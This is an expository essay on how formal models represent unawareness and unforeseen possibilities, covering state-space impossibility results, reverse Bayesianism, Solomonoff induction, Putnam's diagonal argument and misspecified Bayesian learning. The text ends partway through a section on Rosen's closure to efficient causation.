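*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, meaning that she had not foreseen any such disease, not that she had heard of it and couldn't explain it. She had no probability for AIDS, just as the two-word weather table had none for hail. By contrast, someone who gives an event zero probability would happily bet everything she owns against it, as Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*.

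Economists usually model knowledge with a single set of states. An event is a set of states, so "hail" is the set of all states in which it hails. The agent knows that an event has occurred if it includes every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether an agent in such a model could be unaware of an event. For someone who has never conceived of hail, their assumptions are:

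- Plausibility: if she is unaware of hail, she doesn't know that it is hailing, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of hail in particular.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of hail, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: she knows anything that is true in every state.

Each assumption applies to every event, not only to hail. Now suppose that in some state she is unaware of hail.

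1. By AU introspection, she is unaware of the event "she is unaware of hail".
2. By plausibility, applied to that event, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of hail.
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of hail. So "she does not know that she is unaware of hail" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, she therefore knows it, which contradicts step 2.

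So she can't be unaware of hail in any state, and the same proof works for every other event. If U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E, K(E) the set in which she knows E, ¬ means "not" and S is the set of all states, the whole proof fits on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Dropping necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if the agent knows whatever follows from something she knows, then being unaware of one event means knowing nothing. They give a three-state model that avoids both assumptions and allows some unawareness, but its agent can be aware of an event without knowing the most obvious truths about it, such as that if it rains, it rains. If this is ruled out, an agent unaware of anything is again unaware of everything.

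An example based on Sherlock Holmes shows how a model that seems good can fail. On some nights a man breaks in and the dog barks, on others a dog gets in and the cat howls, and on the rest nobody comes and the house is quiet. Watson understands the barking and the howling but infers nothing from silence, so on quiet nights he considers all three states possible. He then doesn't know that there is a human intruder, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on at every level, which looks like unawareness. But the quiet night is the only state in which he is unaware of a human intruder, so the event that he is unaware of one is the same as the event that the night is quiet. The model makes him aware of that event, and therefore aware of the intruder he is supposed to be unaware of.

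Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that the proof needs the axioms to hold in every state of a model, while the arguments for the axioms concern only states that describe real situations. Other states only show what the agent considers possible. Modellers usually represent an agent's not knowing something by including a state she considers possible in which it is false. So to represent step 2, they need a state in which she knows that she is unaware of hail. That state would be absurd as a real situation, but it is only there to describe her ignorance. Fritz and Lederman construct a model in which the axioms hold in the real state and the agent there is unaware of something.

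They prove another impossibility, whose axioms need to hold in only one state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both. In a standard model, sentences that are true in the same states express the same event, so "it rains" is the same event as "it rains, and it either hails or doesn't". Someone aware of rain is then aware of "it either hails or doesn't". That is the negation of "it both hails and doesn't", so she is aware of the latter too, and therefore of hail.

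Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by distinguishing between attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that in some of these senses, people can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts. But it is hard to see how someone could have the concepts for "rain and hail" without the concept of hail, and novelty of the space is a matter of concepts. Modellers do seem to need something other than a single set of states to represent this kind of unawareness.

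### A separate list for each vocabulary

Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to states serving as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of the world. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, separate these roles by using several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary. They arrange the spaces in a lattice, with richer vocabularies above poorer ones, and link each state to its less detailed versions below.

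In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) illustrates this with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value by $20, and a potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The top space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Below it are two spaces with two states each, one covering only whether there is a lawsuit and the other only whether there is an innovation. The bottom space has a single state that covers neither.

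Whatever the true state in the top space, the owner considers two states possible, the two that mention only the lawsuit. He knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, so he places her in the bottom space. The buyer thinks in the innovation space and places him in the bottom space too. If she offers $100 a share, he thinks he can't lose by selling, because in his view the shares are worth $100 or $80, and she thinks she can't lose by buying, because in her view they are worth $100 or $120.

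The lattice blocks the earlier proof at its third step. The statement "She does not know that she is unaware of hail" is now true only in states whose vocabulary includes hail, not in every state, so necessitation no longer implies that she knows it.

The buyer in this example never suspects that she has missed anything. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo model an agent who can. They start from a logic by Ronald Fagin and Halpern, which gives the agent a list of sentences she is aware of in each state. She explicitly knows a sentence if it is on her list and is true in every state she considers possible. Halpern and Rêgo add sentences that begin "there is some proposition such that". An agent can then know that there is some proposition she is unaware of, without having any such proposition on her list. In this first version, she could not be uncertain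 whether she had thought of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) allows that uncertainty by letting the language vary from state to state.

### Whose vocabulary describes the gap?

In the example of the firm, the modeller has to know about both the lawsuit and the innovation to write down the top space. Schipper remarks that if the buyer saw one of Fagin and Halpern's models, she would become aware of the lawsuit. He also objects to their "implicit" knowledge, which covers sentences not on the agent's list. He compares this to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but unfortunately isn't aware of it.

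These models therefore represent the difference between a richer vocabulary and a poorer one, but they don't help a modeller find what is missing from her own. Critics of formal theories can say that their original complaint about the agent now applies to the modeller, and they are largely right. However, theorists can prove results about every lattice at once without saying what the richer spaces contain. A modeller can also apply "there is some proposition I am unaware of" to herself, and reason correctly about her own unawareness as long as she doesn't have to name what she has missed.

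### The hypothesis "none of the above"

Someone who suspects that her list of hypotheses is incomplete can add an entry, like the diary's "other" column, for the possibility that none of them is true. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem, call this entry the catch-all hypothesis.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows why someone might want a theory that can represent what the agent has not thought of. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of salmonella in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of this is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, in a careless kitchen and 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, in a careful one. If she began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses, she should now consider a careless kitchen 3.2 million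 times as probable as a careful one. She can't tell from that figure that both hypotheses fit the evidence badly. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated and turn positive whatever she tests.

If she had given contaminated strips a probability of 1% at the start, the five tests would have raised it to 98%. She could have assigned that 1% to a catch-all instead, but she could not have worked out how the tests should change it. For that she needs the catch-all's likelihood, which is the probability of five positives if neither kitchen hypothesis is true. Contaminated strips would make this 1, and strips too old to react would make it 0. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all such alternatives, weighted by their probabilities, and she doesn't know the alternatives or their weights.

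Without this likelihood, she can't calculate the total probability of the evidence, so she can't calculate the probability of a careless kitchen either. She can still compare the careless kitchen with the careful one, because the unknown total cancels out.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recount that the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 to leave the catch-all without a numerical probability. John Earman (1992) considered giving it one and "shaving off" a share for each new theory, but he was not satisfied. If the catch-all starts at 0.1, all theories added later must share that 0.1, so later theories tend to start with less and less. He also thought shaving off poorly described scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different.

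Wenmackers and Romeijn's own proposal, open-minded Bayesianism, gives the catch-all a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the old catch-all splits into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, while the ratios between the older hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. The inspector can then count her five test results as evidence that the strips are contaminated, even though she ran the tests before she thought of that hypothesis.

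But this framework allows for new hypotheses, not new kinds of evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible observations, and they fix the list of observations beforehand. The catch-all therefore already contains every hypothesis anyone could propose about positive and negative strips. If a strip turned a colour nobody had listed, the inspector could not record it.

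Letting old evidence support new hypotheses also has a drawback. Bayesians value a guarantee that if the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, her forecasts will eventually agree with it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, because people can keep proposing hypotheses tailored to past data. After ten tosses of a fair coin, someone can propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and then a head. This fits the ten tosses perfectly, whereas a fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. If the next toss is a tail, someone can propose another hypothesis that fits all eleven.

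The paper restores a version of the guarantee by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did. The inspector's five positives then no longer support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. She would have to run a new test, perhaps on a glass of clean water.

### Making room for hail

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how an agent's beliefs might change when she discovers something she had not thought of. Suppose the keeper of the weather diary gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and sun 0.4, then learns about hail and gives it 0.1. The paper's rule scales the probabilities of rain and sun down by the same factor, to 0.54 and 0.36, so rain is still one and a half times as probable as sun. If the keeper later rules out hail, ordinary Bayesian updating divides both figures by 0.9 and restores 0.6 and 0.4,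 which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism". The rule does not determine what probability hail should get.

Karni and Vierø build their states from acts and outcomes. A state specifies the outcome of every act, so two acts with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, and some probability shifts from the old states to the new ones. Their example is Columbus, who could not have included a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four old states in two and divides that state's probability between the two.

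The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample to the rule. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and thinks Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to her that a second tenant may live there. Under the rule, Bob and the landlord should remain equally likely. But "the landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were also equally likely before. If she preserves both ratios, the landlord must be as likely to be singing as Bob alone and as likely as the two tenants combined, so the second tenant must have probability zero.

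A defender can reply that "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" used to be the same event for the guest, and that she must decide which of them inherits its probability. Suppose she gives the second tenant 0.1. If she treats him as a new state alongside the old ones, the landlord and Bob get 0.45 each. If she treats him as part of an old state, "a tenant is singing", the landlord keeps 0.5 and Bob gets 0.4. The rule is consistent either way, but it doesn't determine which she should choose.

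This choice can matter a lot. After the inspector thinks of contamination, "careless kitchen, working strips" remains 3.2 million times as probable as "careful kitchen, working strips". But if she had given contamination a probability of 1% from the start, whatever the kitchen was like, the probability that the kitchen is careless would be only about 51%, because contaminated strips provide no evidence about the kitchen.

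Other defenders separate becoming aware of something from learning about it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) divides the change into an expansion of the state space, which preserves the ratios, and an ordinary update on any information that came with the new idea. This is sensible, because new ideas often carry information. If the owner of the firm mentions a lawsuit, the buyer may reasonably wonder why he brought it up. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the related worry that one party may expand another's awareness for strategic reasons. However, separating the two steps makes the rule hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any apparent violation to information that came with the new idea.

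Schipper asks why someone who has just found her list of states defective should keep trusting probabilities based on it. Suppose she has 90% confidence in one set of probabilities and 10% in a rival set, and always acts on the one she trusts most. After a discovery, there may be ten ways to extend the favoured set, each with 9% of her confidence, and only one way to extend the rival, with 10%. She then switches to the rival, which changes the ratios between her original probabilities. This result depends on her acting on a single set. If she averaged over all the sets, weighted by her confidence in each, the ratios would stay the same.

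### Acting without a full list of actions

Many people have to act before they know all their options. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study this with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's action in each state determines the chances of the next state and the reward. In their version, the agent begins knowing only some of the available actions, but she can always choose a special action called "explore", which leaves her in the same state and sometimes reveals a new action. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, which uses up time even if no good idea comes.

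The agent's prospects depend on D(t), the chance that her t-th attempt to explore succeeds if one action remains to be found and all her earlier attempts have failed. D(t) rises for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because each failed attempt leaves her fewer places to try. It falls for someone who is looking for a proof and begins to doubt that one exists.

Suppose D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

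(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

which is always more than one half. However long she explores, she will probably never find the action. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability of t failures is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero, so she is certain to find it eventually.

In general, the outcome depends on whether the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is finite. If it is, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there is a chance that she never finds the action. No algorithm can then guarantee near-optimal behaviour when a missing action would improve her rewards, even if she knows how many actions there are and how much reward the missing one would bring. If the sum is infinite, she can learn to act near-optimally, because 1 − D(t) is never more than e^−D(t). The probability of t failures is therefore at most e^−(D(1) + … + D(t)), which falls to zero as the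 sum grows. The time needed is polynomial in the relevant quantities if the sum grows like log t, but it can be exponential if the sum grows only like log log t.

Halpern and colleagues also provide an algorithm, URMAX, that achieves this. It treats known actions that it has not tried often enough as if they gave the maximum reward, which leads it to try them. It also explores each state a set number of times. With ten states and an allowed failure probability of 5%, it explores a state until the chances of discovery on each attempt add up to ln(4 × 10/0.05), or about 6.7. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, that takes 669 attempts.

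This is a good reply to the claim that a formal procedure can act only on the options its author listed at the start. URMAX works without a description of the missing actions or a count of them. But in this model exploring delivers each new action ready to use, and Halpern and colleagues deliberately leave out how. They say one could treat a mathematician's options as a set of English texts, though she would probably not think of her search that way. So critics can still say that the model omits the step they care about, in which a new option comes to mind.

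The result also assumes a fixed, finite set of actions, and "near-optimal" means close to the best achievable with those actions. If new possibilities keep arising, as Kauffman argues, there may be no fixed optimum to approach.

URMAX also needs D(t) as an input. For someone learning to fly a helicopter by trying settings at random from a finite set, D(t) is constant and the sum is infinite. An inventor cannot tell from any record of past attempts whether the sum is finite, because that depends only on her chances of success in future attempts.

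## Can a learner cover every possible hypothesis, and what if the truth lies outside its list?

The food inspector went wrong because her list of hypotheses did not include contaminated test strips. The most ambitious formal response to this problem is a learner proposed in 1964 by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of complexity. Its list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including those nobody has thought of.

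### Every program on one list

The learner receives a sequence of zeros and ones. Before each digit, it gives a probability that the digit will be 1. For the two-word weather diary, 1 could stand for sun and 0 for rain. A hypothesis is a program that calculates the probability of the next digit from the digits so far, as the weather table does. The source of the digits can involve chance. For example, a program for a fair coin gives a probability of one half every time.

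Leaving out a hypothesis amounts to giving it zero probability, which no evidence can raise, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) stresses. A learner can do this by accident. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers someone who begins by treating every proportion of black ravens, from none to all, as equally likely. After she sees n black ravens, her probability that the next k are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 black ravens, she gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next million are all black. In an endless population, she gives zero probability to all ravens being black, because spreading her belief evenly over infinitely many proportions left each one with zero probability. If she had started by giving that hypothesis a probability of one half, 1,000 black ravens would have raised it to 99.9%.

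Solomonoff's learner gives every program some weight. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many programs and the total must not exceed one. A program n bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance that n tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. (The total stays within one if no program is the beginning of another.)

Shorter programs therefore get more weight. Suppose "sun every day" takes 10 bits and "sun for 50 days, then rain every day" takes 18. After 50 sunny days, both programs have predicted perfectly, and the shorter one is still 2⁸, or 256, times as probable. Rain on day 51 would eliminate the shorter program. Many people see the extra weight on shorter programs as a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that simplicity contributes much to the learner's success, because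 that success depends on giving every hypothesis some weight, however small.

### How large the errors can be

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the source's true probabilities. That program is part of the learner's weighted average, so the learner gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore never more than K ln 2. For a forecast of a single binary digit, the squared error is at most half the expected value of this logarithm. Adding up over the whole endless sequence gives

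expected total of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

For a source of 100 bits, the total squared error is at most about 35. An error of 0.1 in a forecast adds 0.01 to this total, so the learner can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 forecasts, however long the sequence runs. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff proved the first bound of this kind 14 years after he proposed the method.

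If the source involves no chance, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Each time the learner considers the wrong digit more likely, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The true program started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and never loses any, so this can happen at most 100 times.

This partly answers the earlier objection that a universal notation may contain the right description without anyone picking it out. Here the learner uses the data to pick it out, and nobody has to conceive of it first. Hutter adds that a learner with this list never needs a catch-all hypothesis or a rule for new hypotheses, because it has no new hypotheses to add.

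The figure of 35 bits depends on the programming language as well as the source. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, but Sterkenburg points out that for a particular sequence this number can be as large as anyone likes.

The bound also assumes that the source's probabilities are computable. Hutter defends this assumption by saying that a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. But the thesis is about what people can work out mechanically, so he needs a stronger claim about physics. Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Observation alone can't settle the question, since for any finite record there is a program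 that fits it.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's project of using formal rules to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took the project's aim to be a universal learning machine. Putnam argued that such a machine would have to eventually detect every computable pattern and be computable itself, and he proved that nothing can do both.

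The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence that defeats it. Each digit is 0 if the predictor, having seen the earlier digits, gives 1 a probability above one half, and is 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next digit more than an even chance. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and following this rule.

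Applied to the rule for ravens, which gives (number of ones + 1)/(number of digits + 2) as the probability of another 1, the construction begins like this:

| Digits so far | Probability of 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The ones and zeros alternate, an obvious pattern that this predictor will never learn. A better predictor could recognise alternation, but the construction would then produce a different sequence that the better predictor would fail to predict.

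Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor misses some computable pattern. But someone who knew that pattern could build another predictor that included it from the start. The argument therefore gives critics a rigorous version of the claim that every formal learner misses something, but it doesn't show that there is a pattern that all formal learners miss.

### Why Solomonoff's learner escapes

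Solomonoff's learner detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's proof it can't be computable. The first obstacle is that no program can list every usable hypothesis and nothing else, because some programs get stuck and never produce another probability, and no general method can identify them all in advance. In 1970 Leonid Levin avoided this problem by including the programs that get stuck in the list. Running more programs for longer then gives successive approximations of the learner's probability for a given sequence, and these approximations never decrease.

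A forecast, however, is the ratio of two such probabilities, one for the digits so far followed by a 1 and one for the digits so far. Suppose a day of computing gives 0.02 and 0.04, so the forecast is 0.5. After a week the figures might be 0.02 and 0.10, which lowers the forecast to 0.2, and after a month 0.09 and 0.10, which raises it to 0.9. The forecast will settle down eventually, but nobody can tell in general how close it is to its final value.

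Sterkenburg argues that this blocks the most promising defence of the method. Levin's broader class of probability assignments contains one that does about as well as any other in the class, whatever the data. It would be a universal learner if the class represented every possible learning method. But people learn by making forecasts, and the forecasts are harder to compute than the probabilities behind them. Counting every forecast that can be approximated in this looser way as a possible method doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's construction also works for these forecasts and for every wider class in the standard hierarchy of computability.

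Someone who uses the method must also stop computing at some point and make a forecast. If a program can determine when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, people cannot carry out the method by following rules. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) similarly concludes that no computable approximation keeps the long-run behaviour of the ideal predictor.

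Putnam believed that scientists had a method that avoided the problem. They keep the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data, and move to the next when it fails. This will find any true computable hypothesis, as long as someone eventually proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method's success then depends on the proposals. If a program generates them, the diagonal argument shows that the program and method together cannot find every true computable hypothesis. If they may come from outside, a Bayesian can use them too. So Putnam's argument favours people over machines only if people invent hypotheses in a way that no program could, which he did not show.

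### Does predicting the data amount to having the concepts?

Solomonoff wanted to forecast directly from past data, without formulating scientific laws. Putnam found it implausible that any rule could do this without relying on theory. Even an ideal learner might therefore predict everything it observes and still lack the concepts that critics say formal models can't supply.

Suppose the learner receives the digits of a video recording instead of a two-word diary. It can then represent hail before the first hailstorm, since a picture of hail is an arrangement of pixels. Some programs on its list simulate clouds, ice and gravity. If these predict the video well, the learner will come to rely on them, and its forecasts will show white lumps falling, bouncing and melting at the right rate. Being able to make such forecasts is most of what anyone wants from a concept of hail. The learner could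 also handle new words in a stream of newspaper text, because a new word is a new string of familiar letters, and the learner gives that string some probability before anyone has printed it.

Critics can reply that hail is novelty inside the hypothesis space here only because someone installed a camera. Hutter's learner uses a finite alphabet chosen in advance. If its only input were the two-word diary, it could forecast sun and rain very well but never hail, just as no calculation from weight and diameter can pick out Cariani's magnetic coin. The learner's programs also have no labels. A program that predicts the video perfectly may have no separate part that corresponds to hail, and each forecast averages over a vast number of programs. Anyone who wants the chance of hail tomorrow needs the concept of hail to specify which pictures count.

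The point about sensors seems right, but it applies equally to people. The lack of labels matters to anyone who wants to understand or discuss the forecasts, but less to someone who only needs to know when to cover the crops.

A more serious limitation is that the bound restricts how many errors the learner makes, but not when it makes them. After 50 sunny days, the program that correctly predicted rain had only 1/256 of the weight of its simpler rival, so the rain would have surprised the learner. The learner anticipates every computable novelty in the sense that it gives each one some probability, but that probability may be tiny until the event happens.

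### When no hypothesis on the list is true

Any learner that people can run is computable, so by Putnam's argument it will miss some patterns. In practice, statisticians use lists of hypotheses far shorter than Solomonoff's. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that all the models used in social science are false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them.

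A model is misspecified if its list of hypotheses omits the true one. Bayesian updating then usually favours the hypothesis closest to the truth, where distance is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the hypothesis's. If a hypothesis has distance d and the smallest distance on the list is d*, its probability after n observations is roughly its starting probability times e^(−n(d − d*)).

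Suppose it rains on 60% of days at random, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, 30% and 80%. Their Kullback-Leibler distances from the truth are 0.192 and 0.105. If the learner starts out treating the two as equally probable, then after 100 days, 60 of them rainy, it considers 80% about 6,200 times as probable as 30%. It is now nearly certain of a figure that is 20 percentage points too high.

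If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's list contains only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads, which it starts out considering equally likely. The odds in favour of 75% are then 3 to the power of heads minus tails, or 59,049 to 1 when heads lead by ten. In endless tossing, heads and tails are each certain to take leads this large again and again, so the learner will keep moving from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

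Gelman and Shalizi add that the hypothesis closest to the truth may not give accurate values for the quantities scientists care about, or even the best predictions. A Bayesian learner cannot detect this from within its own model, because the model gives probability zero to the data on which the learner would fail to find the truth.

With more complicated lists, updating may not even concentrate on the closest hypothesis. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They applied ordinary linear regression, which assumes equally noisy measurements, to data whose noise varied from point to point. As data accumulated, the learner favoured needlessly complicated models that predicted badly. This can happen because an average of bad hypotheses may predict better than any one of them. For example, if one hypothesis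 gives a fair coin a 25% chance of heads and another gives it 75%, both are wrong but their average is right. Bayesian updating can then favour hypotheses that improve the average, even though each predicts badly by itself.

Their remedy is to slow learning by raising each likelihood to a power below one. With a power of one half, the odds of 6,200 to 1 in the rain example would fall to about 79 to 1. Slower learning helps in regressions like theirs, but in the rain example it would only delay the wrong answer.

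### Guarantees that assume nothing about the source

Another branch of learning theory does not assume that any hypothesis is true. It treats hypotheses as experts whose forecasts the learner combines, and compares the learner with whichever expert turns out best. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that expert's total loss.

Suppose 100 experts begin with equal weight, and the loss for each forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The combined forecast gives any sequence at least one hundredth of the probability that the best expert gave it, so the learner's regret is never more than ln 100, or about 4.6. This bound holds however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

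Counting wrong predictions requires a different method. In each round the learner follows an expert chosen at random in proportion to the weights, then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by e^(−η), where η (eta) is a small number. With N experts and T rounds, a standard result limits the expected number of errors beyond those of the best expert to

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the learner slow to favour good experts, while a large one makes it overreact to bad luck. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.061, so each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. Each term then comes to about 76, and the learner is expected to make at most about 152 more errors than the best expert, or 1.5 for every 100 rounds.

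The learner can also leave room for experts that are not yet on its list. Suppose it reserves a thousandth of its weight for a new expert and, until one arrives, treats that share as agreeing with the combined forecast. After the new expert arrives, the learner's logarithmic regret towards it is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This bound holds whatever ideas the expert is based on, and nobody has to describe them in advance.

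But doing nearly as well as the best expert is little use if all the experts are bad. If the best one is wrong 4,900 times in 10,000, the guarantee allows about 5,052 errors, more than the roughly 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. Gelman and Shalizi object that such results concern only a learner's performance on past data, not how it will do on new cases. That is fair, though the guarantee will also hold for the longer record once those cases arrive. The comparison also takes the sequence as given, but an agent such as AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's learner to decisions, affects what it will see next through its actions. And the experts forecast from a fixed set of outcomes, so if that set omits hail, even the best expert can't predict it.

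### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi think statisticians should stop looking for a list that contains the truth. They recommend fitting a model, simulating data from it, and checking whether the simulated data resemble the real data. The learner that was nearly certain of 80% rain would fail this check, because its simulations would usually have 76 to 84 rainy days in 100 and the real record has 60. A statistician can see that something is wrong without having a better hypothesis. The food inspector could have used the same kind of check to notice that five positive tests were very unlikely in either kind of kitchen.

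One of their own cases concerns income and voting in the United States. They began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the data. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed too, especially when they added ethnic groups. They expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

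A strict Bayesian can object that it makes no sense to reject a list containing every hypothesis someone is willing to consider. Gelman and Shalizi reply that there are always models they haven't thought of. They also deny that scientists could use Bayes' theorem to choose between broad theories, because scientists would have to give a theory some probability before they had heard of it. Solomonoff's learner does give theories probabilities in advance, but nobody can run it.

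This supports part of the critics' case. Gelman and Shalizi, statisticians who use formal models every day, hold that no fixed model is enough, and that people have to step outside it to find its faults and replace it. But stepping outside one model is different from stepping outside all formal procedures. A program can simulate data, compare them with recorded data and flag a mismatch. Gelman and Shalizi also mention a fully mechanical way of replacing models, which is to pick one at random, keep it until its errors grow too large, and then pick another at random. They say it "could work surprisingly well under some circumstances".

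In Gelman and Shalizi's examples, people decided which graphs to draw and used them to choose what kind of model to try next. Gelman and Shalizi give no rules for this, and Gelman acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). The lack of rules is weak evidence that none could exist. Putnam's argument implies that any program that did all of this work would miss some computable pattern, and so would the statisticians if a program could reproduce how they work.

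## Has anyone shown that living agency cannot be computed?

Gelman and Shalizi gave no rules for finding a better model, but a program might still be able to find one. To rule that out, someone would have to prove that people or other organisms can do something no program can. The oldest attempt starts from Gödel's theorem. Later ones start from how cells make themselves, from organisms' ability to pick out what matters, and from the unpredictability of complex systems.

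### Minds and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the argument from Gödel in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in The Emperor's New Mind (1989) and Shadows of the Mind (1994). Suppose a formal system F proves exactly the statements about whole numbers that a certain mathematician can prove.

1. If F is consistent, there is a statement G that F cannot prove.
2. G is true if and only if F does not prove it.
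3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, so she can see that G is true.
4. She can therefore prove something that F cannot, so F does not match her after all.

Lucas and Penrose concluded that no formal system, and so no machine, can do everything a human mathematician can. Penrose then looked for an uncomputable physical process in the brain. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed one in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside nerve cells.

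Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak step in 1960. The mathematician can see that G is true only if she knows that F is consistent. Otherwise, she can prove only "if F is consistent, then G", and F can prove that too. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A system that matched everything she can prove might be enormously complicated, and there is no reason to think she could prove it consistent either. Her confidence in her own reasoning would not prove that it is consistent. Gottlob Frege was confident in his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

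In his second book, Penrose considered a mathematician who believes that she is the formal system F and that her reasoning is sound, and he derived a contradiction from these beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from her claim to know that her reasoning is sound, and that it arises whether or not she is a machine.

The argument also works only for a mathematician with unlimited time. A real mathematician proves finitely many theorems in her life, and a simple program can print any finite list. In 1951 Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He favoured the first option but did not claim to have proved it.

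### Rosen's circle of causes

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based his argument on how organisms maintain themselves. He adapted two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. If b = f(a), the answer to "why b?" can be "because of a", the material cause, or "because of f", the efficient cause. For a loaf of bread, the flour is a material cause and the baker is the efficient cause. In physics, f is a law of nature, and physicists usually have no answer to "why f?" Rosen thought biologists do, because an organism produces its own f.

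Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his reasoning in three equations:

- Metabolism: B = f(A). Here A is the food and energy that come in, f is roughly the set of enzymes that process them, and B is the resulting network of chemicals.
- Repair: f = Φ(B). Enzymes wear out, so a second function, Φ (phi), makes new ones from B.
- Replication: Φ = B(f). The repair function needs replacing too, and B does this.

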